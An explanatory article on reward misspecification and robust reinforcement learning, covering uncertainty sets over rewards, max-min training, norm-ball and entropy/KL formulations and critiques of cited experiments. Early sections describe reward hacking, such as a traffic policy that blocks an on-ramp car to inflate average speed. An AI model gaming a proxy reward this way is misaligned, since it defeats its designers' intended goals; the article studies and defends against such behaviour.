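# Reward misspecification and robust reinforcement learning: building uncertainty sets over plausible rewards, and where they waste effort

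## What is reward misspecification, and how does robust reinforcement learning respond to it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, calculated by a formula that the designers wrote or a model that they fitted to human judgements. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between that formula or model and what the designers want. Some mismatch is normal, because real tasks mix many aims, some of them hard to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but cannot measure it, so they reward clicks or watch time instead.

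The base reward is the reward function that designers write or learn and then use for training. The intended reward is the unknown function that would express what they want. When the base reward stands in for a hidden objective, as watch time does for well-being, it is also called the proxy reward. Because the base reward may be wrong, designers using reward-robust reinforcement learning specify a set of rewards that might be the intended one, and train the agent to do as well as it can under the worst of them.

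### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. In traffic control, the state might list the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the action might be an acceleration. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

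A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, though it may be random, such as braking with probability 0.3 and accelerating with probability 0.7. A history-dependent policy may also depend on all earlier states and actions.

The return of a policy π under a reward R is the expected total of the rewards it collects, with later ones counting for less:

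J(π, R) = expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after any given step.

A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, weighting a visit at step t by γ^t. Its entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Some authors multiply the entries by 1 − γ so that they sum to one, which only rescales returns.

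### A traffic controller that stops the traffic

Pan and colleagues studied a simulated highway with an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a trained policy sets the acceleration of some of the cars trying to merge. The intended reward penalises commute time and acceleration. The proxy reward is average velocity, which seems similar. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars a little. Larger networks earned a higher proxy reward by stopping the car on the ramp. The cars on the main road, which far outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average velocity rose. Average commute time also rose, because the cars on the ramp never completed their trips.

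Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured a version of this case in which the intended reward is minus the total commute time. On that reward, a policy modelled on human driving scored −2.28 (in thousands). A policy trained directly on the intended reward scored −0.93, but such training is possible only in a simulation where someone has written that reward down. The policy trained on average speed scored −57.38, about 25 times worse than the policy modelled on human driving.

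Average speed was a reasonable choice. Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that higher speeds go with shorter commutes in human-like driving. This correlation failed because training led the policy into situations that human drivers rarely create, such as waiting on a ramp indefinitely.

A designer can also include the right quantities in a proxy but give them the wrong weights, for example by penalising acceleration too lightly, which allows too much carbon emission. Or the proxy can cover too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion into local streets. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards across four environments. Five of them led to lower intended reward as the policies grew more capable, and the other four did not. So a misspecified reward can be harmless, but a designer who cannot write down the intended reward cannot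 directly tell whether theirs is.

### The max-min problem

Suppose the traffic designers suspect that speed may be the wrong target. They could put average speed and commute time, on a common scale, into an uncertainty set U, meaning the collection of rewards that they treat as possible values of the intended reward. Robust training then solves

maximise over policies π: the minimum, over rewards R in U, of J(π, R).

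The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, and max-min training searches for the policy that maximizes it. The problem is often read as a zero-sum game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imagined adversary, who knows that policy, then picks the reward in U that gives it the lowest return.

In an invented example, merging earns a return of 7 if speed is the right target and 6 if commute time is, while blocking the ramp earns 9 for speed and 1 for commute time. Training on speed alone selects blocking. Max-min training selects merging, because its worst-case return is 6 and blocking's is 1, but this gives up 2 units of return if speed was the right target. The common scale matters because the adversary compares returns across different rewards. Multiplying one reward by ten leaves its own best policy unchanged but can change which reward gives the lowest return.

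A policy's regret under a given reward is the return it loses compared with the best policy for that reward. In the example, merging has a regret of 2 if the intended reward is speed and 0 if it is commute time, while blocking has a regret of 0 for speed and 5 for commute time. Some methods minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the lowest return, which can lead to a different choice of policy.

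Robust reinforcement learning maximises the worst-case return over the rewards in U because maximising the average return would bring back the original problem. If the designers assigned probabilities to the rewards, a policy's average return would equal its return under the average reward. They would therefore be training on one fixed reward again, as exposed to its flaws as before. This equality holds because the return is linear in the reward, a property that also makes the max-min problem solvable.

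### Return is linear in the reward

To compute a return, one can go through time step by step and add up the discounted rewards. One can equally group the terms by state-action pair, and ask how much discounted time the policy spends at each pair and what the pair pays. The second way gives

J(π, R) = sum over all pairs (s, a) of μ(s, a) × R(s, a),

where μ is the occupancy measure of π. In the language of linear algebra, return is the inner product of occupancy measure and reward. If a policy spends 3 of its 10 discounted steps waiting on the ramp, then raising the reward for waiting by 1 raises its return by exactly 3, whatever the other rewards are.

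In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) builds the theory of uncertain rewards on this formula, for known and fixed transition probabilities. Given μ, the adversary minimises a linear function over U. If U has flat sides, this is a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

The agent's side simplifies too, because the agent gains nothing from remembering its history. An occupancy measure must balance at every state: the discounted time spent there equals the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow in from all states. These equations are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a flat-sided convex body whose shape does not depend on the reward. Each point in that body gives a stationary policy, which chooses each action in a state in proportion to the discounted time spent taking it there. Every history-dependent policy therefore has a stationary counterpart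 with the same occupancy measure, and hence the same return under every reward in U. It follows that a stationary policy solves the max-min problem whenever U is compact (here, closed and bounded).

If U is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its rewards, then the maximum and the minimum can be swapped, so the agent's best worst-case return is the same whether the adversary moves first or second. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves both results for compact convex sets. Neither result requires U to be rectangular, that is, to let the adversary choose the reward in each state independently of the others. Without rectangularity, however, the best policy may depend on the starting state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting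 state.

For a finite list of candidate rewards, the problem is a single linear program. It maximises a number t over the possible occupancy measures μ, subject to the return of μ under each candidate being at least t.

### Why the robust policy may have to toss a coin

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the max-min problem may not. Grand-Clément shows this with an example that has one state and two actions. Under one candidate reward, the first action gives 1 and the second gives 0; under the other, these values are swapped. A policy that takes the first action with probability x has a worst-case return of min(x, 1 − x)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, either deterministic policy has a worst-case return of 0, while choosing each action with equal probability at every step gives 5.

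In this model, a policy can use past states and actions but not past rewards. This is the natural assumption for misspecification, since an agent in training does not observe the intended reward. If it could, it could try an action once, see whether it was rewarded, and then settle on the good one, for a return of ½ + γ/(1 − γ), which is 9.5 here.

If U were convex, seeing its rewards would not improve an agent's worst-case return. The convex version of the example contains every mixture of the two candidates, including the reward that gives ½ for either action, and no policy can achieve a return above 5 under that reward. The same mixture shows that training only on the least favourable reward in U can fail to produce a max-min policy. When the maximum and minimum can be exchanged, such a reward exists, and the max-min policy is among the best policies for it. But here the least favourable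 reward gives ½ whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal for it, including "always take the first action", whose worst-case return is 0.

### Uncertain transitions are harder

Most work on robust decision processes concerns uncertainty about the transition probabilities rather than the reward, and little of the above applies to it. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing them at one state alters how often the agent reaches the others. The set of possible occupancy measures also depends on the adversary's choice. A history-dependent policy can beat every stationary one, because the agent observes which states it reaches and can infer the adversary's choice from them.

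Even evaluating one fixed policy against a general convex set of transitions is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which only one state gives a reward and the adversary tries to delay the agent's return to it. The longest possible delay is a tour through every other state, and deciding whether a network allows such a tour is a classic hard problem. Keeping the transitions fixed is therefore a real restriction, but it makes large, irregular sets of rewards manageable.

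### What the guarantee rests on

If the intended reward is in U, a max-min policy's return under it is at least the policy's minimum return over U, by the definition of a minimum. This guarantee depends entirely on U containing the intended reward. For instance, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on how far a policy improves on a known reference policy under the true reward, assuming that the true reward lies in the set. When designers build the set from random data, the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true reward. Grand-Clément sets this as an exercise for transitions, and the same argument works for rewards.

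An uncertainty set can fail by omitting the intended reward. One common kind of set includes every reward that differs from the base reward by at most some constant at each state-action pair. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. This happens in the ramp example, where total commute time grows the longer the car waits, while average speed stays high. A set of modest radius around the speed reward would exclude the commute-time reward, so max-min training on that set would give no guarantee about commute time.

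The obvious remedy is to enlarge the set, but a set can also be too large. If it contains all rewards with values between −1 and 1, the adversary can pick −1 everywhere against any policy. Every policy then has the same worst-case return of −1/(1 − γ), which gives training no basis for choosing among them. The set may well contain the intended reward, so the guarantee is sound, but it is useless for selecting a policy. Less extreme sets produce excessive caution. Gadot and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that may head for the wrong destination if its designers ignore reward uncertainty, but may never approach the right one if they allow for too much.

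The size of an uncertainty set is also a poor measure of how much its rewards differ in the policies they favor. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual sets contain many different reward functions that rank all policies in the same order. An adversary that switches between these functions changes the reward values without finding a worse case for the agent.

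## How is a set built by distance from the base reward?

Designers who cannot say how their base reward is wrong can still include every reward that lies close to it. To measure closeness, they list the differences between two rewards at all state-action pairs and combine the list into one number. The usual tool is an Lp norm:

‖x‖_p = (|x₁|^p + |x₂|^p + …)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1.

The Lp ball of radius α around a base reward R₀ contains every reward R with ‖R − R₀‖_p ≤ α. With p = 1, the distance ‖R − R₀‖_p is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rewards over all state-action pairs. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance, and as p grows towards infinity it approaches the largest single difference. If two rewards differ by 3 at one state-action pair, by 4 at another and nowhere else, they are 7 apart in L1, 5 apart in L2 and 4 apart in L∞.

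### One budget or many

The radius limits how far the adversary can move rewards from the base reward, and designers can apply it in three ways. In a per-pair set, each state-action pair has its own radius, so each reward varies within its own interval. In a per-state set, each state has its own radius, which the adversary divides among the actions in that state. In a coupled set, a single radius covers the whole table of rewards. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the per-pair and per-state sets, which are both rectangular. Gadot and colleagues study the coupled set.

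Suppose the radius is 1 in the L2 norm and a policy takes one action in each of two states. A per-state adversary can lower both rewards by 1. A coupled adversary can lower either reward by 1, or both by about 0.71, because 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1.

Using a coupled set therefore assumes that the base reward is not badly wrong everywhere at once. This assumption suits a reward with a few isolated mistakes better than one that depends on a faulty sensor, since that fault could affect every state together. Gadot and colleagues argue that coupled sets are also practical, because designers who estimate the set from data need to estimate only one radius. For uncertain transitions, Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular. *Efficient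 Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which also concerns transitions, nevertheless reports that much of the theory and many applications have used per-pair sets. Rectangular sets are attractive mainly because they are easier to compute with.

### The worst reward in the ball

For a coupled ball, Gadot and colleagues derive the adversary's best reply in closed form. The adversary adds a change x to the base reward, which changes the return of policy π by the sum of μ(s, a) × x(s, a), where μ is the policy's occupancy measure. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, implies that a change of size at most α cannot lower the return by more than α‖μ‖_q. Here q is the number that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so p = 1 goes with q = ∞, p = 2 with q = 2, and p = ∞ with q = 1. The adversary reaches the bound by choosing

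worst-case reward at (s, a) = R₀(s, a) − α × (μ(s, a) / ‖μ‖_q)^(q−1),

and the policy's worst-case return is

J(π, R₀) − α‖μ‖_q.

The minimisation over infinitely many rewards has become a regulariser, a term that depends only on how the policy distributes its visits.

Suppose a policy in a single state with two actions chooses the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, so its visit frequencies per step are 0.8 and 0.2. For p = 2, their norm is √(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.82. The adversary lowers the first reward by (0.8/0.82)α ≈ 0.97α and the second by (0.2/0.82)α ≈ 0.24α. The policy therefore loses 0.8 × 0.97α + 0.2 × 0.24α ≈ 0.82α, matching the formula. The table compares this with the other two norms and with a policy that chooses each action half the time.

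| Norm | Change to the two rewards at 0.8 and 0.2 | Return lost per step at 0.8 and 0.2 | Return lost per step at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −α and 0 | 0.80α | 0.50α |
| L2 | −0.97α and −0.24α | 0.82α | 0.71α |
| L∞ | −α and −α | α | α |

With p = 1, the adversary lowers only the most visited pair's reward, by the full α, so the loss depends only on how often that pair is visited. With p = 2, it lowers each reward in proportion to how often its pair is visited. With p = ∞, it lowers every reward by the full α. Over a whole run with γ = 0.9, the reward changes are the same, but the losses are ten times larger.

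The L1 and L2 penalties favour policies that spread their visits, and this can change which policy training selects. Suppose two actions have base rewards of 0.73 and 0, and α = 1. Ordinary training always takes the first action. Max-min training with the L2 ball takes it 80% of the time, because at that mixture the adversary brings both rewards down to about −0.24 and the agent gains nothing by changing the mixture. This policy earns about 0.15 less per step under the base reward than always taking the first action, but it raises the worst case from −0.27 to −0.24. If the first action's base reward were at least 1 higher than the second's, max-min training would always take the first action too.

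Spreading visits is a sensible precaution if exploiting a flaw means repeatedly returning to the same few pairs. The car that waits forever on the ramp does this, but so does a delivery robot that stays at its charging dock after finishing its work. The penalty applies to both alike because the ball does not encode where the base reward is likely to be wrong. Designers who have that information can use a weighted norm, which Gadot and colleagues also cover, to restrict the adversary's changes more tightly at trusted pairs. In the two-action example, a weight of 4 on the first action and 1 on the second reduces the L2 loss from 0.82α to 0.45α.

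The penalty also depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states. Replacing every state with four identical copies, visited equally often, halves the L2 norm of the occupancy measure. A radius is therefore meaningful only for a particular table of states and actions.

### A box of equal width leaves the policy unchanged

The L∞ ball is the same as a per-pair set with radius α at every pair. In a task that continues indefinitely, it does not affect which policy is chosen.

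Max-min training on a box, where each reward can differ from the base reward by up to α, selects the same policies as ordinary training on the base reward, whether α is 0.01 or 1,000. The worst case for every policy is the base reward minus α everywhere, and Grand-Clément notes that adding a constant to all rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged in this kind of task. Because the entries of every occupancy measure sum to 1/(1 − γ), the worst case lowers every policy's return by α/(1 − γ), or 10α when γ = 0.9. The guarantee remains valid, but the policy optimised for the base reward already has the best guarantee available. The set of all rewards between −1 and 1 is the special case where the base reward is zero everywhere, so every policy ties.

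Unequal interval widths do affect the policy. A per-pair set subtracts the sum of μ(s, a) × α(s, a) from the policy's return, which is equivalent to ordinary training on the lower end of each interval. There is therefore no game to solve, and a deterministic policy suffices. The policy avoids a state-action pair only if its interval is wide compared with the others, so the method depends on whether designers can say which rewards they trust less.

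Per-state sets lie in between. They lower a policy's worst-case return by the sum over states of μ(s) × α(s) × ‖π(s)‖_q, where μ(s) is the discounted time spent in state s, α(s) is the set's radius there, and π(s) is the vector of action probabilities. A deterministic policy has ‖π(s)‖_q = 1 in every state, so if all states have the same radius α, every deterministic policy loses the same α/(1 − γ). For p below infinity, a set with equal radii can therefore only encourage randomising within states, much as an entropy bonus does.

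The equal-width result changes when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. The entries of the occupancy measure then sum to the expected discounted length of the episode, and the box subtracts α times that length from the return. Suppose that, without discounting, a short route takes 5 steps and earns 10 in total, while a long route takes 20 steps and earns 12. A box of width 0.1 lowers these totals to 9.5 and 10, so the long route is still better. A box of width 0.2 lowers them to 9 and 8, so the short route is better. More uncertainty therefore makes ending the episode more attractive, which helps if the danger is that the agent wanders, but does harm if the agent can end an episode by crashing. This happens because the designers treat the reward after the episode ends as known to be zero. If they gave that period the same uncertainty as the rest, or fixed the length of all episodes,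 the box would again leave the choice of policy unchanged.

The result also depends on maximising return rather than minimising regret. Under an equal-width box, the regret adversary can raise the rewards a competing policy would collect while lowering those the agent collects, so how much regret it can add depends on how much the two policies' visits differ. In the two-action example, with a gap of 0.73 and α = 1, the policy with the smallest maximum regret takes the first action about 68% of the time.

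### Sets over reward distributions

If the reward for a state-action pair is random rather than a fixed number, designers can put a ball around its probability distribution. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for every pair, with the same budget ρ at each. Its method searches a tree of simulated futures. At each pair, it takes the lowest mean reward that any distribution in the ball allows and adds the discounted worst-case value of what follows. As the number of simulations n grows, the error in its estimate of the starting state's worst-case value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as ordinary tree search.

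Expected return depends only on mean rewards, so each ball of distributions reduces to the lower end of an interval. Its width depends on the distance measure. Take a reward that is 10 or 0 with equal probability, and so has a mean of 5:

- Total variation distance measures how much probability moves, however far it moves. A budget of 0.1 lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability from 10 to 0, which lowers the mean to 4.
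- Chi-squared distance measures squared changes relative to the original probabilities. For small budgets, it lowers the mean by √ρ standard deviations, so a budget of 0.04 also gives 4.
- Wasserstein distance counts how far the probability moves as well as how much. A budget of 1 lowers the mean by 1, again to 4.

An equal Wasserstein budget at every state-action pair lowers every mean reward by the same amount, unless rewards reach the bottom of their permitted range. Like the equal-width box, it then has no effect on the policy in a continuing task. A chi-squared ball lowers noisy rewards most, but it cannot introduce outcomes that the original distribution ruled out. If a formula always gives 7 at some pair, the chi-squared ball there contains only 7, however wrong the formula is. The ball guards against misjudged noise, so designers who fear that the formula itself is wrong need something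 else.

Dam and colleagues tested their planner on a gambling problem, a slippery grid and option pricing, but only with uncertain transitions. In the option-pricing test, which they describe as a test of reward robustness, the uncertain quantity is the probability that the price rises. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence about reward sets.

### Why the usual recursion is too cautious for a coupled set

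The standard way to solve a Markov decision process is the Bellman recursion. It sets the value of each state to the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and repeats this until the values converge. The robust version uses the lowest immediate reward that the set allows at each state.

Each of these minimisations involves only one state, and the recursion does not track how much of the budget the adversary has used in other states. With a coupled budget of 1, the adversary therefore uses the full 1 in every state. Gadot and colleagues prove that the values converge to the solution for the smallest per-state set that contains the coupled set. The same problem arises with uncertain transitions, for which Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which this kind of recursion works.

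The difference can be large. If a deterministic policy divides its visits equally among 100 states and γ = 0.9, each relevant entry of the occupancy measure is 0.1. The policy can then lose at most α × √(100 × 0.01) = α under a coupled L2 ball of radius α, whereas the robust recursion gives a loss of 10α.

The error also affects behaviour. Suppose one of these states offers a second action with the same consequences but a slightly lower base reward. The recursion mixes the two actions whenever the gap in base reward is less than α, although the coupled problem calls for mixing only when the gap is less than α/10. When the gap is between α/10 and α, the recursion gives up return to protect against a combination of errors that the designers had excluded.

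*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses volume to argue against rectangular sets. The paper is about uncertain transitions, but the same geometry applies to rewards. A circle fills 79% of the smallest square around it. In ten dimensions, a ball fills about 0.25% of the smallest cube around it, and in twenty, about one part in 40 million. Nearly all of the cube's volume is near its corners, where many quantities are far from their base values at once.

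Volume exaggerates the harm, though, because the adversary uses only one reward at a time, and the harm depends on how much farther that reward can lower the return. Replacing an L2 ball with the cube around it multiplies the worst-case loss by at most the square root of the number of state-action pairs, a factor of 10 for 100 pairs. Because the cube has the same width for every state-action pair, in a continuing task it makes the value estimate far too low but produces the same policy as ordinary training. The smallest per-state set can also change the policy by encouraging too much randomisation.

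### Training with a coupled set

To evaluate a policy under a coupled ball, Gadot and colleagues compute its occupancy measure, use that to calculate the worst-case reward, and run the ordinary Bellman recursion with that reward. This takes about as much work as ordinary evaluation. Improving the policy is harder. Choosing the best action in each state is not enough, because the new policy has a different occupancy measure and therefore a different worst-case reward.

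They use gradient steps instead. The gradient of the worst-case return is the ordinary policy gradient, calculated under the current worst-case reward. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, they prove that the gap to the best worst-case return shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps. The proof excludes p = 1 because the penalty then depends on the largest visit frequency and has a kink wherever two state-action pairs tie for the most visits.

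Kumar and colleagues extend coupled balls to transition probabilities by having the adversary first divide its budget among the state-action pairs and then use each share separately. The coupled ball is therefore a union of infinitely many per-pair sets. For rewards, this approach again gives the penalty α‖μ‖_q, but there is no equally simple formula for transitions because return is not linear in them. Their algorithm finds the worst-case return of a fixed policy by repeatedly halving the range in which the loss must lie. For L2 balls, each step uses an approximate method based on eigenvectors.

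The conference version, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for evaluating a policy against a coupled L1 ball of transitions. Evaluation is NP-hard for general convex sets, but the proof needs sets with many separate linear constraints, whereas a norm ball has a single overall budget. Training remains much more computationally demanding than with uncertain rewards. In the earlier version, the bound on the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε⁸, compared with 1/ε for uncertain rewards.

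### Do coupled sets give better policies?

Gadot and colleagues first compared coupled and per-state L2 sets on small, randomly generated problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and 5 actions. They trained policies on the base reward with various radii, then tested them on 1,000 rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on the base reward, with correlated errors across the table. Neither method used this distribution in training. The score was the mean return over the worst 5% of the test rewards. The coupled set gave better scores and was less sensitive to the radius.

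The design favoured the coupled set because both methods used the same α, but the per-state adversary could change the reward by up to α in every state. With 15 states, its changes could add up to an L2 distance of almost 4α. Some of the sensitivity to the radius may therefore reflect the size of the set rather than its shape.

The score also resembles the coupled objective. Return is linear in the reward, so Gaussian errors produce Gaussian returns, and the mean of the worst 5% lies about 2.06 standard deviations below the average. If the errors were independent, each with standard deviation σ, the expected score would be J(π, R₀) − 2.06σ‖μ‖₂, which is exactly the worst-case return under a coupled L2 ball of radius 2.06σ. Correlations weaken the match, but the experiment mainly confirms that a coupled set works well when errors are roughly coupled. It also covers few problems because it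 uses only one random seed. Its errors are centred on the base reward, unlike those of a proxy that consistently rewards the wrong behaviour.

Gadot and colleagues' second experiment used two simulated control tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, and in Ant, a four-legged robot must move forward. They added a penalty to each reward that applied only within a certain range, which covered small accelerations in Mountain Car and positions near the centre line in Ant. They fixed this range at 1 during training, then varied it during testing from 0 to 2 for Mountain Car and from 0 to 4 for Ant.

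They compared their coupled method with PPO, the 
standard policy-gradient algorithm it builds on, and with domain randomisation, which trains on many variants of the reward. Each method ran with 10 random seeds. The coupled method outperformed both when the test range differed greatly from the training range, even though domain randomisation had trained on the kinds of change used in the test.

It also beat PPO when the reward had not changed, which protection against reward changes cannot explain. Gadot and colleagues point to earlier findings that regularisers can improve average performance, and the same effect may account for some of the advantage under changed rewards. A comparison with an ordinary entropy bonus of similar strength would have helped to separate the effect of regularisation from that of protection against reward changes, but PPO had no entropy bonus in Ant and only a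 small one in Mountain Car. The experiment also did not include a rectangular set, so it does not show that coupling was responsible for the advantage.

The published update rule raises a further doubt. In tasks this large, the method must learn the occupancy measure from samples. A state's occupancy depends on the states that lead into it, but the published rule updates each state's estimate using the state after it. In a chain where the agent starts in one state, moves to a second and then stops, the second state has an occupancy of γ, but the rule gives it 0. If the code follows that rule, the Mountain Car and Ant experiments did not use the theoretical penalty for a coupled ball.

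## What reward set does an entropy or KL penalty imply?

Max-min training on a norm ball of rewards is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on how the policy distributes its visits. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already include a penalty or bonus, usually to keep the agent exploring or to stabilise training, and the common ones also correspond to max-min training on some set of rewards. Designers who use one have therefore chosen an uncertainty set, even if they have not examined it.

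The two most familiar terms are entropy and KL divergence. In a state with n actions, the entropy of a policy is

H(π) = −(sum over actions a of π(a) log π(a)).

With natural logarithms, it is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and log n for one that chooses evenly among all n. The KL divergence from a reference policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over actions a of π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The KL divergence is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Training adds λ times the entropy to the return, or subtracts λ times the KL divergence from it, where λ sets the strength of the term.

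### Convex conjugates

A convex curve, such as a parabola, never dips below any of its tangent lines. One can therefore describe the curve by giving, for each slope, the height of the tangent line with that slope. The convex conjugate of a function f records these heights:

f*(y) = max over x of (xy − f(x)).

The tangent to f with slope y is the line xy − f*(y), where f* is the conjugate of f. At each x, the highest of these lines has height f(x). For f(x) = x², the conjugate is y²/4, so the tangent with slope 2 is 2x − 1, which touches the parabola at x = 1.

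If x is a policy and y is a cut in rewards, the product xy is the expected reward the policy loses. A convex penalty on the policy therefore equals the maximum, over the cuts an adversary could choose, of this loss minus f* evaluated at the cut. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) base their analysis in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* on this reading.

The conjugate of negative entropy is the log-sum-exp function, log(sum of exp(x(a))), which behaves like a smoothed maximum. For the numbers 3 and 1, it gives about 3.13. It exceeds the largest entry by at most log n, where n is the number of entries.

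### The set behind an entropy bonus

Take a single state with base rewards R₀(a), and let the adversary lower the reward for action a by x(a), with negative values for increases. Suppose it may choose any changes that satisfy

λ log(sum over a of exp(x(a)/λ)) ≤ ε.

Because log-sum-exp is the conjugate of negative entropy, every policy and every list of changes satisfy

sum of π(a) x(a) ≤ λ log(sum of exp(x(a)/λ)) − λH(π).

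The left side is the return that the policy loses. Inside the set, the first term on the right is at most ε, so the loss is at most ε − λH(π). The adversary reaches this limit by choosing x(a) = λ log π(a) + ε. Hence

worst-case return of π = (sum of π(a) R₀(a)) + λH(π) − ε.

The budget ε is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best worst-case return also maximises reward plus λ times entropy.

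Suppose two actions have base rewards of 1 and 0, a policy takes them 80% and 20% of the time, λ = 1 and ε = log 2, or about 0.69. The worst-case reward is 1 − log 0.8 − log 2 ≈ 0.53 for the first action and 0 − log 0.2 − log 2 ≈ 0.92 for the second. Raising the second action's reward allows a larger cut to the first action's reward within the same constraint. The worst-case return is 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.61. This matches the formula, which gives 0.80 + 0.50 − 0.69 (expected base reward plus entropy minus ε).

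The best policy for this set takes the first action about 73% of the time. Under this policy's worst-case reward function, both actions earn 0.62, so the agent gains nothing by changing the mixture. Always taking the first action earns 1 under the base reward, compared with 0.73 for the mixture, but its worst case is only 0.31. Always taking the first action would be optimal with an L2 ball of radius 1, but it is never optimal with an entropy bonus, however large the gap in base rewards, because the rate at which entropy increases is unbounded as an action's probability approaches zero.

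A reward satisfies the log-sum-exp bound exactly when every policy's return under that reward is at least the policy's regularised objective minus ε. Training depends on λ but not on ε, which only determines how many rewards the guarantee covers and how much return it guarantees. Any intended reward enters the set once ε is large enough, but each unit added to ε lowers the guaranteed return by one unit.

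### When the set leaves out the base reward

If every x(a) is 0, the base reward is unchanged and the left side of the bound equals λ log n. The entropy set therefore contains the base reward only if ε is at least λ log n. With two actions and λ = 1, this threshold is log 2, which is the budget in the example.

Practitioners normally add the entropy bonus and subtract nothing, which corresponds to ε = 0. Every reward in that set is higher than the base reward for every action. In the example, the "worst" reward becomes (1.22, 1.61). Brekelmans and colleagues object that a guarantee covering only increases is of little use to someone who fears that the reward is too generous. They also attribute to this choice of ε a surprising argument in Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, that stronger regularisation may make a policy less robust. At ε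 = 0, the set shrinks as λ grows. If both rewards change by the same amount, they must rise by at least 0.69 when λ = 1 and by at least 1.39 when λ = 2.

Replacing entropy with KL divergence removes both oddities. The bound becomes

λ log(sum over a of π₀(a) exp(x(a)/λ)) ≤ ε,

and the worst-case return becomes the base return minus λKL(π‖π₀) minus ε. The weights π₀(a) sum to one, so leaving every reward unchanged makes the left side 0, and the set contains the base reward from ε = 0 upwards. It also grows with λ.

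If the reference policy chooses evenly among n actions, the KL divergence is log n minus the entropy. The two penalties then differ by λ log n per step, and they select the same policy in a task that continues indefinitely. The worked example is therefore also the KL set with an even reference and a budget of 0. The penalties may select different policies when the policy can affect the length of an episode, because an entropy bonus adds to the return at each extra step and a KL penalty subtracts from it.

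### From one state to many

Eysenbach and Levine prove the entropy result for whole decision processes. Their uncertainty set bounds the log-sum-exp discrepancy, summed over an episode and averaged over the states the policy visits. Their theorem equates the worst-case return with the entropy-regularised objective for some positive ε, but the proof drops a constant. The equality holds as written only at ε = 0. Otherwise, ε must be subtracted from the objective, which changes the guarantee but not the policy.

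The reward set depends on the policy because the discrepancy is averaged over the states the policy visits. In the KL version, suppose a reward is 1 lower for every action in one state and unchanged elsewhere. The average discrepancy is 0.1 for a policy that spends 10% of its time in that state and 0.9 for one that spends 90% of its time there. With ε = 0.5, the reward is in the first policy's set but not the second's. On the simulated highway, the commute-time reward could therefore be in the set of a policy that merges but not in the set of one that blocks the ramp, so the guarantee might not cover the policy that causes the trouble.

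The set is fixed in advance, instead of moving, if the adversary faces the log-sum-exp limit separately in every state, with the same per-step budget. Eysenbach and Levine use such a set in their examples and describe its adversary as weaker. This per-state set is smaller than the averaged set, but over a fixed number of steps the worst-case return is the same, because the worst reward in the averaged set already uses an equal share of the budget in each state. Policy entropy and policy KL penalties can therefore be read as max-min training on a per-state set, and designers can ask before training whether the intended reward might lie in it.

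### Prices, intervals and more general objectives

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved the broadest version in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. It applies to any objective that is a concave function of the occupancy measure and meets a mild continuity condition, including objectives for imitating an expert or exploring without a reward. The adversary may choose any bounded reward but incurs a penalty given by a convex conjugate. For soft actor-critic, which uses an entropy bonus, this penalty grows exponentially as the chosen reward drops below the base reward.

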